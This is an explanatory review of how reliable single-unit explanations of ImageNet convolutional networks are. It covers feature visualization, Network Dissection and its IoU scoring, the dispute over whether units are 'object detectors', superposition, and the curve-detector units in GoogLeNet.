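# How reliable are explanations of single neurons in ImageNet classification networks?

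## Units, explanations and what it means to trust them

An ImageNet classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, among them "school bus", "bell pepper" and more than a hundred breeds of dog. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version that most researchers train on dates from 2012 and holds about 1.3 million. Since then, researchers have tried to describe these networks by finding out what each small part responds to. The description may be a synthetic picture, a handful of photographs or a word.

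### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the filter, across this grid. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the window by learned weights and adds up the results. Many networks then set negative sums to zero, which is called ReLU. Each filter produces one map of numbers, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and the next layer takes all of their maps as its input.

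After a series of such layers, over which the maps get smaller, a final linear layer computes one weighted sum per category, and the softmax function turns the 1,000 sums into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights until the correct category tends to get the highest probability. It doesn't specify what the layers in between should compute, so their units need explaining.

### What counts as a unit

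A "unit" can be either a single channel of a convolutional layer (one filter together with its map) or a single neuron of a fully connected layer, where each neuron receives every output of the layer below (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *Don't trust your eyes*). A neuron gives one number per image, while a channel gives a map, which researchers usually reduce to one number by taking the average or the maximum over positions (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*). In both cases, the resulting number is the unit's activation, written f(x) for an image x. The choice of reduction matters because an average favours patterns that fill the picture, such as a textured wall, while a maximum will pick up one small object in a corner.

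AlexNet, the eight-layer network whose success in 2012 made this kind of model dominant, has convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, so its units are channels in the earlier layers and neurons in the later ones. The same is true of VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built from 3-by-3 filters stacked 16 to 19 layers deep. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the 22-layer GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. Its modules run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) lists it at 7 million parameters, compared with 60 million for AlexNet and 138 million for the 19-layer VGG. GoogLeNet's units are channels, of which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic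 Interpretability in Vision Models*, count roughly seven thousand.

ResNet adds each block's input to its output through a residual connection. A researcher can study a channel inside a block or in the sum that leaves it, and the two may behave differently because the sum also includes what earlier blocks computed. DenseNet concatenates feature maps instead of adding them, so each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its block. Liu, Mao and colleagues built ConvNeXt by modifying a ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer (*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, 2022). Each ConvNeXt block first applies a separate 7-by-7 filter to each channel. It then mixes the channels and expands their number fourfold, applies GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, and finally reduces the channels to their original number (*Slimmable ConvNeXt*, 2026).

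The vision transformer (ViT) drops the sliding window almost entirely. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and adds one extra vector, the class token, from which it later reads the category. Each layer applies self-attention, which passes information between patches, and then a small fully connected network, which treats each patch separately. ViT-Base, a common size, has 12 such layers, and the small network in each is 3,072 neurons wide, for a total of 36,864. Zimmermann and colleagues took their ViT units only from these fully connected networks. Each neuron there produces a value for every patch, so it is more like a channel than like a neuron at the top of AlexNet.

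### Three kinds of explanation

Feature visualization makes a picture to order. The researcher freezes the network's weights, picks a unit, and looks for the image that activates it most:

x* = argmax f(x)

No formula gives x* directly, so the search goes uphill in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent. It begins with an image of random noise. At each step a computer works out, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower f, and moves all pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

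xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. The method works like ordinary training, except that it updates the image and keeps the weights fixed. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009 as activation maximization.

In this bare form it mostly fails. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, applied it to the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, they got an image that the network classified as a bell pepper and that no person would recognize as anything. Photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel grids. Training constrains the network on photographs only, and the search is free to wander off into high-frequency noise. The remedy is regularization, a penalty R(x) on images that look unnatural:

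x* = argmax [f(x) − R(x)]

R might measure how much neighbouring pixels differ, so that it penalises smooth images less. Other versions blur the image slightly after every step, or shift, rotate and rescale it before every step so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. Later methods constrain the search in more elaborate ways. These techniques produce better pictures, but the result now depends on R as well as on the unit, so two researchers with different penalties will get different images for the same f.

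A visualization for "bell pepper" often still shows several fragments of pepper scattered over the frame. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the network learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or whether repeating a fragment is the easiest way to increase f. They also note that runs starting from different noise images tend to produce similar pictures, so a second run that agrees with the first is weak evidence that nothing else excites the unit.

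Natural exemplars avoid the realism problem. Researchers run a whole dataset through the network and keep the photographs that activate the unit most, commonly the top nine. But a photograph contains many things. If the unit fires for a bird on a branch, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, we cannot tell from that picture alone whether it responds to the bird or the branch, and the dataset may not contain an image that would settle the question.

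Labelling a unit from its strongest images can also miss its weaker responses. Suppose that a late layer of a ResNet contains a unit whose nine strongest ImageNet photographs all show dogs, with activations around 10. The same unit gives about 4 for carpets, whether or not a dog is lying on them, and close to 0 for nearly everything else. Someone who looked only at those nine, about one in every 144,000 photographs, would call the unit a dog detector.

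Written labels replace the looking with a search over words. Yan and colleagues give a general form that fits most labelling methods. Each candidate concept is a function c(x), the probability that image x shows the thing in question, which comes from human annotators or from a model trained on images and text. The method computes a similarity between f and each c over a set of images, the probing dataset, and returns the concept with the highest similarity:

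ĉ = argmax sim(f, c), over all c in the candidate list

Network Dissection, the pioneering method of this kind, compares a unit's activations with image regions that people have marked by hand, while CLIP-Dissect gets its concepts from an image–text model. Both methods return the best match from a list of concepts, even if nothing on the list describes what the unit responds to. The similarity measure can also mislead. In their simulations, Yan and colleagues count a unit as "on" for its top 5% of images, so a label that applied to no image at all would agree with the unit 95% of the time. Raw accuracy is therefore a poor guide here, even though it stabilizes fastest of the five measures they compared as the probing dataset grows.

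### Units that respond to several things

A short label or a single picture suits a unit that responds to one thing, but many units respond to several. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses "polysemantic" only for neurons that fire for many unrelated features, and distinguishes them from multifaceted neurons, which fire for many different types of feature. The distinction is not always clear. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit in CaffeNet that responds to human and lion faces, which most people would accept as one idea. Dogs and carpets seem unrelated, but a hypothetical unit that responds to both may be detecting a shaggy texture they share. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the share of polysemantic neurons in GoogLeNet grows with depth.

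That work also developed the best-known account of why such units exist. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Drawn as arrows, the three point 120 degrees apart. The second neuron is positive for green and negative for blue, so no one-word label fits it. The colours can still be recovered by measuring how far the pair of activations points along each colour's arrow and setting negative results to zero. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for the other two, which become 0, so it is recovered exactly.

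*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a limit of superposition for the same geometry. If all three features are present in equal strength, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as when no feature is present. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one image.

Shi and colleagues show that a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons each represent one feature, rotating the features' directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and the directions are still at right angles. Their definition of superposition therefore requires that the features' directions overlap and that one decoding procedure can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy, regardless of how single neurons behave. Nobody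 has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained network comes from crowding and how much from causes like this rotation.

Coherent top examples are weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which examined the inputs that most strongly activated random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons) and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons. That study used a language model, so the rate may not carry over to images. If features do lie along mixtures of neurons, sparse autoencoders can be used to try to learn those mixtures, so that they can be explained instead of single neurons.

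### Four things "reliable" can mean

People may mean different things when they call an explanation reliable, and an explanation of the invented dog unit could be reliable in one sense but not in another.

**Prediction.** A person should be able to use an explanation to predict how the unit will respond to images that weren't used to make it. One common check is a forced-choice test, in which people see the explanation and pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more. The label "dog detector" helps them choose between a dog and a bridge, but not between a carpet that activates the unit at 4 and a bridge that activates it at 0. Moderate activations like that 4 deserve as much attention as the peaks, because later layers receive them too, and they could make up most of the unit's output on a collection of living-room photographs. Yan and colleagues imagine a more serious case,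 in which a neuron in a chest X-ray model is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to markings specific to one hospital, so the label would stop predicting its responses once the images came from elsewhere.

**Stability.** The explanation should also survive a change of method or of probing dataset. On photographs of rooms without pets, a labelling method would name the invented unit "carpet". To measure stability, Yan and colleagues redraw the probing dataset 100 times at random, with repeats allowed, rerun the labelling each time, and keep the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave steadier and more concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". This test doesn't measure how labels would change with a different image collection, and the mathematical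 guarantees in the same work assume that the probing images are a random sample of the images one cares about. A stable label can also be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues consider a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images.

**Effect on the output.** A label can match every activation of a unit without showing how the rest of the network uses those activations. Testing that requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which sets the unit to zero or a constant and records how the class scores change. Suppose ablating the invented unit barely changes the scores for dog breeds, because many other units also respond to dogs, but lowers the score for "prayer rug" (an ImageNet category). "Dog" would then describe when the unit is most active but misdescribe its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues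 separate such claims on a six-level scale. The claim that a layer contains information about a feature is near the bottom. The claim that the feature changes behaviour is four levels higher and requires evidence from an intervention.

**Comparison between architectures.** Researchers often score explanation quality and rank networks by it. The ranking means little unless the explanations are equally well made for each network. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that researchers have tuned the settings of feature visualization mostly on GoogLeNet, and they found no generally accepted procedure for ViTs. A low score may therefore reflect a method poorly suited to the network. The units being compared also sit at different points in the computation. They may be channels at the end of a GoogLeNet module, channels after a ResNet's addition, or neurons inside a ViT's fully connected part. Zimmermann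 and colleagues also state that their approach assumes features line up with single units. An architecture that spreads its features over many units will therefore score lower, even if those features would be just as easy to understand once someone had found the right directions.

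## Network Dissection and the dispute over object detectors

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) described a network trained only to name scenes, such as kitchens or coasts, that contained units that seemed to detect particular objects. It had more of these units than a network trained on ImageNet's object categories. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, there were 151 among the 256 units of the last convolutional layer after scene training and 59 among 256 after ImageNet training. People had labelled the units by looking at the images that activated each one most strongly, which takes too long for networks with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling in *Network Dissection*.

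### From activation map to label

The method needs images in which the locations of concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It has roughly 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including 584 object classes, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Textures and scenes are labelled only for the whole image.

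Network Dissection then runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's activation map. For each unit k, it finds the threshold Tₖ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all images. This makes units with large and small typical activations comparable, but it also gives every unit an "on" region of about the same total size, whether or not the unit responds to anything meaningful.

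The maps are much coarser than the masks. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layers turn a 224-by-224 image into a 14-by-14 map, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The method enlarges the map to the size of the mask by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest map values. It then marks the unit as on wherever the enlarged map reaches Tₖ.

What remains is to compare two sets of pixels, those where the unit is on (M) and those that people labelled with concept c (L). The score is intersection over union:

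IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums include all images with labels of the relevant type. The example below uses invented pixel counts for a unit and the concept "bus".

| Photograph | Bus pixels | Unit on | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus in a street | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Red lorry | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Bus at a depot | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

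The IoU is 1,000/7,000, or about 0.14. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this unit qualifies easily, even though it missed one of the two buses entirely and responded to a lorry. If a unit exceeds the cutoff for several concepts, it is labelled with the one that has the highest IoU. The cutoff is a convention, and changing it changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same.

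An IoU of 0.14 is better than it sounds, because each unit counts as on for a fixed 0.5% of pixels, which limits its score. If buses covered 5% of all pixels, a unit that was on only inside buses could reach at most 0.5/5, or 0.1. The score therefore depends on how common and large a concept is, as well as on how well the unit tracks it.

### How many units matched

Bau and colleagues paid raters to check the labels for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. The raters saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and said whether a phrase described most of them. The last column of the table covers only units for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. The breakdown by type comes from the extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017).

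| AlexNet layer | Units people could interpret | Colour or texture | Part, object or scene | Automatic labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The few remaining units respond to materials. Raters accepted 91% of the human-written labels at conv5, a higher share than for the automatic labels. The automatic method thus produced an acceptable label for about 138 of the 256 conv5 units. The raters saw only the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, so the check doesn't show how those units respond to ordinary images.

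Many detectors in a layer can match the same concept, so the main measure is the number of "unique detectors", meaning different concepts that at least one unit matches. Slides by MIT CSAIL (2017) report that 81 of the 256 units in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet matched an object, but they covered only 40 objects. An extreme case is MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, apparently for an AlexNet very early in training. Many of the units share the label "grass", some with an IoU of 0.14. Evidently, a large share of units can pass the cutoff when the network has barely learned anything, probably because a green patch is enough to match grass.

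ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which came second. They published the counts behind this ranking only as bar charts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the method and gives exact numbers for a VGG-16 trained on the scene collection Places365. The 512 units in the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched 28 object classes and 25 parts. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2017, since the later version counts the top 1% of positions as "on" and uses a different list of concepts.

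The training task mattered as much as the architecture. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks with the same architecture trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects and recognizing them helps to identify the scene. Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data by solving a made-up task, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Using a threshold of IoU ≥ 0.04, MIT CSAIL found that 48 of 256 units covered 21 concepts in an AlexNet that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame. In one that learned to predict the camera's movement, 37 of 256 units covered 13 concepts. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

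### Turning the axes

All of this assumes that single units are the right thing to label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had made the influential claim that single units are not special, and that random mixtures of high-level units are just as interpretable. Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of AlexNet.

At each position in the image, the 256 units of conv5 produce 256 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Multiplying by a random orthogonal matrix Q rotates the axes without stretching anything, so each new "unit" is a weighted mixture of all the old ones. This is the same operation as in the 45-degree example of Shi and colleagues, but with 256 neurons instead of two. Multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so no information is lost. If the original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to conv5, then applying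 Qᵀ to the rotated values and then g gives exactly the same outputs.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, whereas it should have matched about as many concepts as before if all directions were equally interpretable. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also froze the lower layers of the Places365 network and retrained the upper ones, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. The upper layers can therefore learn almost equally well from either version, although only the original has many nameable units.

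This is good evidence that units in these networks line up with human concepts more often than random directions do, but it doesn't show that the units are the best directions available. A concept could lie along a particular mixture of three or four units, and a random rotation would almost never produce that mixture because it mixes all 256 at once.

In the same experiment, the top images (natural exemplars) for the rotated layer's best mixture for the concept "head" looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

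### Monarch butterflies in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, objected to the word "detector". They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7 (fc6 and fc7 are the two fully connected layers before the output), and compared several measures of the units' selectivity (how specifically a unit responds to one class).

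Two of the measures were already in use. Precision is the share of a unit's 60 strongest images that come from a single class. The 2014 work had used a version with human raters and called a unit an object detector above 0.75. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, compares the mean activation μ for images in class A with the mean for all others:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

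The other measures come from signal detection. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of a class's images that activate a unit above some threshold. Specificity is the share of all other images that activate it below that threshold. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus one, and for each unit Gale and colleagues chose the class and threshold that maximized it. They also counted the images of a class that activate a unit more than any image from another class does, a measure they call recall with perfect precision.

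Unit 1199 in fc6, whose best class is the monarch butterfly, shows how far apart the answers can be.

| Measure for unit fc6.1199 | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision in the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Images above the informedness threshold that are not monarchs | over 99% |
| Monarchs that reach the top 60 | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| Monarchs with an activation of zero | 72 of 1,241 (6%) |

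Of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, so anyone who labelled it from natural exemplars would be confident in the label. But a threshold high enough to exclude almost all other images misses 95% of the monarchs, and one low enough to catch most of them also admits many other images. No unit in the sample came close to separating a class completely. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for another monarch unit, in fc7.

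The measures were only loosely related across units as well. The correlation was 0.38 between precision and CCMAS, and 0.15 between precision and maximum informedness. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, while only 14 had a precision that high. One weakness of CCMAS is that a unit that responds to only one image scores a perfect 1. It can also be high for several classes at once, as with one fc7 unit that scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw".

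Gale and colleagues also ran the first quantitative test of what people see in feature visualizations. They used a generator network, which keeps the synthetic images fairly realistic, to produce 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units. Five or six people looked at each unit's panel of 100 images, said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, name matches the class of the strongest photograph |
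|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output (fc8) | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The output units serve as a control, because training assigns each one a category. People could usually name these units, so the low figures for the hidden layers aren't simply due to bad pictures. When people did agree on a name for a hidden unit, it often had little to do with the other measures. For conv5 unit 183, people said "dogs" and the strongest photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

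The 4.3% is about 11 of the 256 conv5 units. The earlier count, which used photographs, was 59 for an ImageNet-trained network of the same size. But Gale and colleagues asked a different question. They told participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit for stripes would count as uninterpretable. The test measures how many units appear to detect objects, and gives little evidence of how many have some simple description.

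Finally, they examined 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus": 7 in a VGG-16 and 17 in a GoogLeNet, both trained on Places365, and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so their test set of 100,000 photographs contained 300 buses. For each unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were not buses. The ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet unit with the highest IoU for "bus" (0.11) had no buses among its top 100.

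### What a defender can say

Much of the gap between the two camps comes from how rare each class is. Informedness is the hit rate minus the share of other images that exceed the threshold. The most informative unit that Gale and colleagues found, again for monarchs, scored 0.91, so it must catch at least 91% of monarchs and fire on at most 9% of everything else. That sounds like a decent detector. But 9% of some 720,000 other photographs is about 65,000, against at most 1,241 monarchs, so around 98% of the images above the threshold could still be something else. (Gale and colleagues report over 99%, slightly more than their other figures seem to allow.)

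On the other side of the dispute, Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that unit 150 in their scene-trained VGG-16, which their method had labelled "airplane", could tell ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The test is fair because the label came from a different set of images. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so 85.6% equals an informedness of 0.71, which is slightly lower than that of either monarch unit. Bau and colleagues presented their result as a success, although their opponents had presented similar numbers as a failure. If recall and specificity were both 85.6%, then among 1,000 photographs, one per class, the unit would flag about two photographs of aeroplanes and 144 of other things.

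Which number matters depends on what the label is for. Balanced accuracy is enough to show that a unit carries information about aeroplanes. Someone who sees the unit fire and wants to know whether the picture contains an aeroplane needs the other figure, and will usually be wrong to conclude that it does. Gale and colleagues call the choice of standard a matter of terminology, but they consider it reasonable to require that a detector have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. This is very demanding for a class that makes up one image in a thousand, because false alarms on 0.1% of the other images would roughly equal the hits even if the unit fired for every image in the class.

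A defender can also object that Gale and colleagues scored each AlexNet unit against one ImageNet class at a time, counting every dog breed separately. A unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would get a false-alarm figure of about 99%, because nearly all the dogs would belong to the wrong breed. This objection can't explain the monarch units' tens of thousands of false alarms, because ImageNet has only five other butterfly classes, with at most 1,300 training images each. It doesn't apply to the buses either, because the test pooled all three bus classes, although some street scenes filed under other categories may well contain a bus.

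Gale and colleagues also did not test the strongest candidates. The best bus unit in their 2020 tests had an IoU of 0.17, while Zhou and colleagues found bus and aeroplane units in ResNet and DenseNet with an IoU above 0.25. And a network doesn't need any single unit to be a good detector if it can combine 25 mediocre ones. Bau and colleagues showed that setting matched units to zero damages recognition of related scenes, so the units contribute to the output.

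Still, the bus figures count against treating the labels as descriptions of what a unit does. One of the two best VGG-16 bus units had a mean activation of 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for other images, and 45 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were buses, 150 times their share of the test set. The unit is a success by this method's standards, but buses account for only about 2.4% of its total activation on the test set because the other images are so numerous. "Bus" describes the unit's peaks reasonably well but covers almost none of the rest of what it passes on to later layers.

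### One list of words for every network

Bau and colleagues presented IoU as comparable across networks, but acknowledged that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept missing from Broden. IoU can therefore rank architectures fairly only if the concept list suits all of them equally well. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, and add that the method is limited to single neurons and equates matching a concept with being understandable to people.

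The list probably favours networks trained on Places, because several of its source collections show everyday scenes, as Places does. Training on ImageNet could lead a network to develop separate units for terriers and spaniels, but if the list has only "dog", all of them together count as one unique detector. Scene-trained networks may therefore score higher partly because the list covers their concepts better. For the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues expanded the list to 1,825 concepts and used a segmentation model instead of people to label them. The model's masks reached a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, so the labels for the longer list were less certain.

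Even with a perfect list of concepts, the number of unique detectors would depend partly on the layer's width and how the network was trained. A wider layer has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet. They also built an AlexNet variant with three times as many conv5 units and found many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy, though a further increase to 2,048 units added little. Adding batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%) but substantially reduced the number of detectors.

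The rotation test raises a more basic problem for such rankings. A rotated AlexNet computes the same function as the original but scores 80% lower. Only the alignment of its features with single units has changed, and an architecture that spreads its features over many units would score lower for the same reason. The method compares how well single units match a list of words, which is a narrower question than which network people could understand better.

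The vocabulary is weakest in the early layers, where raters accepted only 37% of the labels at conv1. The colours and textures in Broden cover few of the simple shapes that these units respond to. The limited vocabulary can also produce odd labels in later layers. People described one conv4 unit in the scene-trained AlexNet as responding to horizontal lines, but the method's closest match was "crosswalk".

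## Curve detectors in GoogLeNet and their counterparts in other networks

Unlike most of the objects in Network Dissection's vocabulary, curves are easy to draw. The GoogLeNet units that respond to them are also only a few layers from the input, so a researcher can trace their connections back to the pixels. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose ten of these units as a test case for sceptics who doubted that hidden units respond to anything people can describe. The work took months instead of the week they had expected.

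The ten units are channels in a layer called 3b. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced this line of research, each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries that face a particular way and have a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata and colleagues make four claims in calling the units curve detectors: each unit responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them (causality); it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures (generality); it has no meaningful second function (purity); and the ten units together cover all orientations (family).

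### Synthetic pictures and sorted photographs

Feature visualization produced curves for these units every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewards variety among the images. If a unit had responded about equally to curves and to fur, for example, some of the images should have shown fur. Adding the term is therefore a better test than restarting the search from new noise. It still can't reveal a second kind of image that excites the unit only moderately, because the search always maximizes the unit's response.

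The pictures also showed unexpected short lines at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues call this "combing" and found it in curve units from many models, including some trained on Places365. They don't settle on an explanation, but combing may come from wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or be a side effect of how earlier layers detect lines. Either way, the word "curve" leaves out a small part of what these units respond to.

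The analysis of photographs concentrated on one unit, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those images could have labelled it "clock". To find which part of an image was responsible, the analysis measured how much each output of the layer below contributed to the unit's value before ReLU. That value is a weighted sum of those outputs, so each contribution is the output multiplied by its weight. Feature visualization turned the whole set of contributions into pictures, which showed curves.

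Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so it covered the middle of the range as thoroughly as the top. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves (such as those too flat or slightly off-angle), images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. The strongest activations came from clear curves and the weakly positive ones from imperfect curves. Values near zero before ReLU came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves facing the wrong way. A unit like the invented dog-and-carpet unit would have failed this test, because a second kind of image would have filled the middle bands.

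One person with a stake in the result sorted all the images, and he found subtle curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of them. The contribution pictures later showed faint curves in some images that he had not classed as curves. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the unit is "superhuman" in these cases. That may be true, but it assumes that the unit detects curves, which is the explanation the sorting was meant to test.

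Taking a fixed number from each band also hides how rare strong activations are. In the whole dataset, most of the images that Cammarata would class as curves probably activate the unit weakly or not at all, because weak and zero activations are so much more common. Labelling errors in that range would make any estimate of recall unreliable, so the study gives no precision-recall curve. Instead, it weights each activation level by how often it occurs and calculates each group's share of the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55%.

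The same kind of calculation gave 2.4% for buses in the VGG-16 "bus" unit. Part of the difference is that curved edges are everywhere, while buses made up only 0.3% of that test set. But the strongest activations alone can't account for the 55%. Cammarata and colleagues report that the unit's positive activations fall off exponentially. If the fall-off is exact, activations more than five times the average positive value contribute only about 4% of the total, and half the total comes from activations below 1.7 times that average. The label must therefore also hold for a good part of the unit's modest activations. The other 45% could be faint curves that Cammarata missed, misfires on noisy images, or something nobody has identified.

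### Drawn curves

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and nobody has recorded their angles and radii. Cammarata and colleagues first worked around this by rotating photographs that excite one of the units and recording how all the units in the family responded. Each unit's activation, plotted against angle, forms a bell-shaped tuning curve centered on the orientation it responds to most strongly. As one unit stops firing, the next begins. If the units had responded to ten different objects that happened to be curved, rotating a photograph would not have activated them in sequence.

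They then drew curves from scratch and varied the angle and radius, a method borrowed from research on animal vision. The activation of unit 3b:379 reached up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. If the unit had been responding to clocks, a bare arc should have activated it far less. Changing the curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

The units also responded somewhat to straight edges at the right angle. A straight edge can be seen as a curve with an infinite radius, but the result could also mean that the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues therefore tested corners made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly to the corner that most resembled that curve. When the researchers rounded off the corner in steps, the maximum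 response rose at every step. The units thus respond somewhat to pieces of a curve and most strongly to the whole, so "curve" describes what they prefer but doesn't cover all the shapes that excite them.

The drawings also revealed two weaknesses that the photographs had not. First, barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so knowing that an image contains a suitable curve isn't enough to predict the activation precisely. Second, the tuning curves of the ten units, plotted around a circle, leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so the family claim holds only roughly for these units alone. The layer's "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly fill the gaps.

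### Reading the weights and writing new ones

The evidence so far relates a unit's output to its input. Olah and colleagues looked at how the network computes that output. The layer below, 3a, already contains simpler curve units, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve unit in 3b. When the two units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The 3b unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along the arc. Simpler units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. For a 3b unit that prefers another angle, the whole pattern rotates to match.

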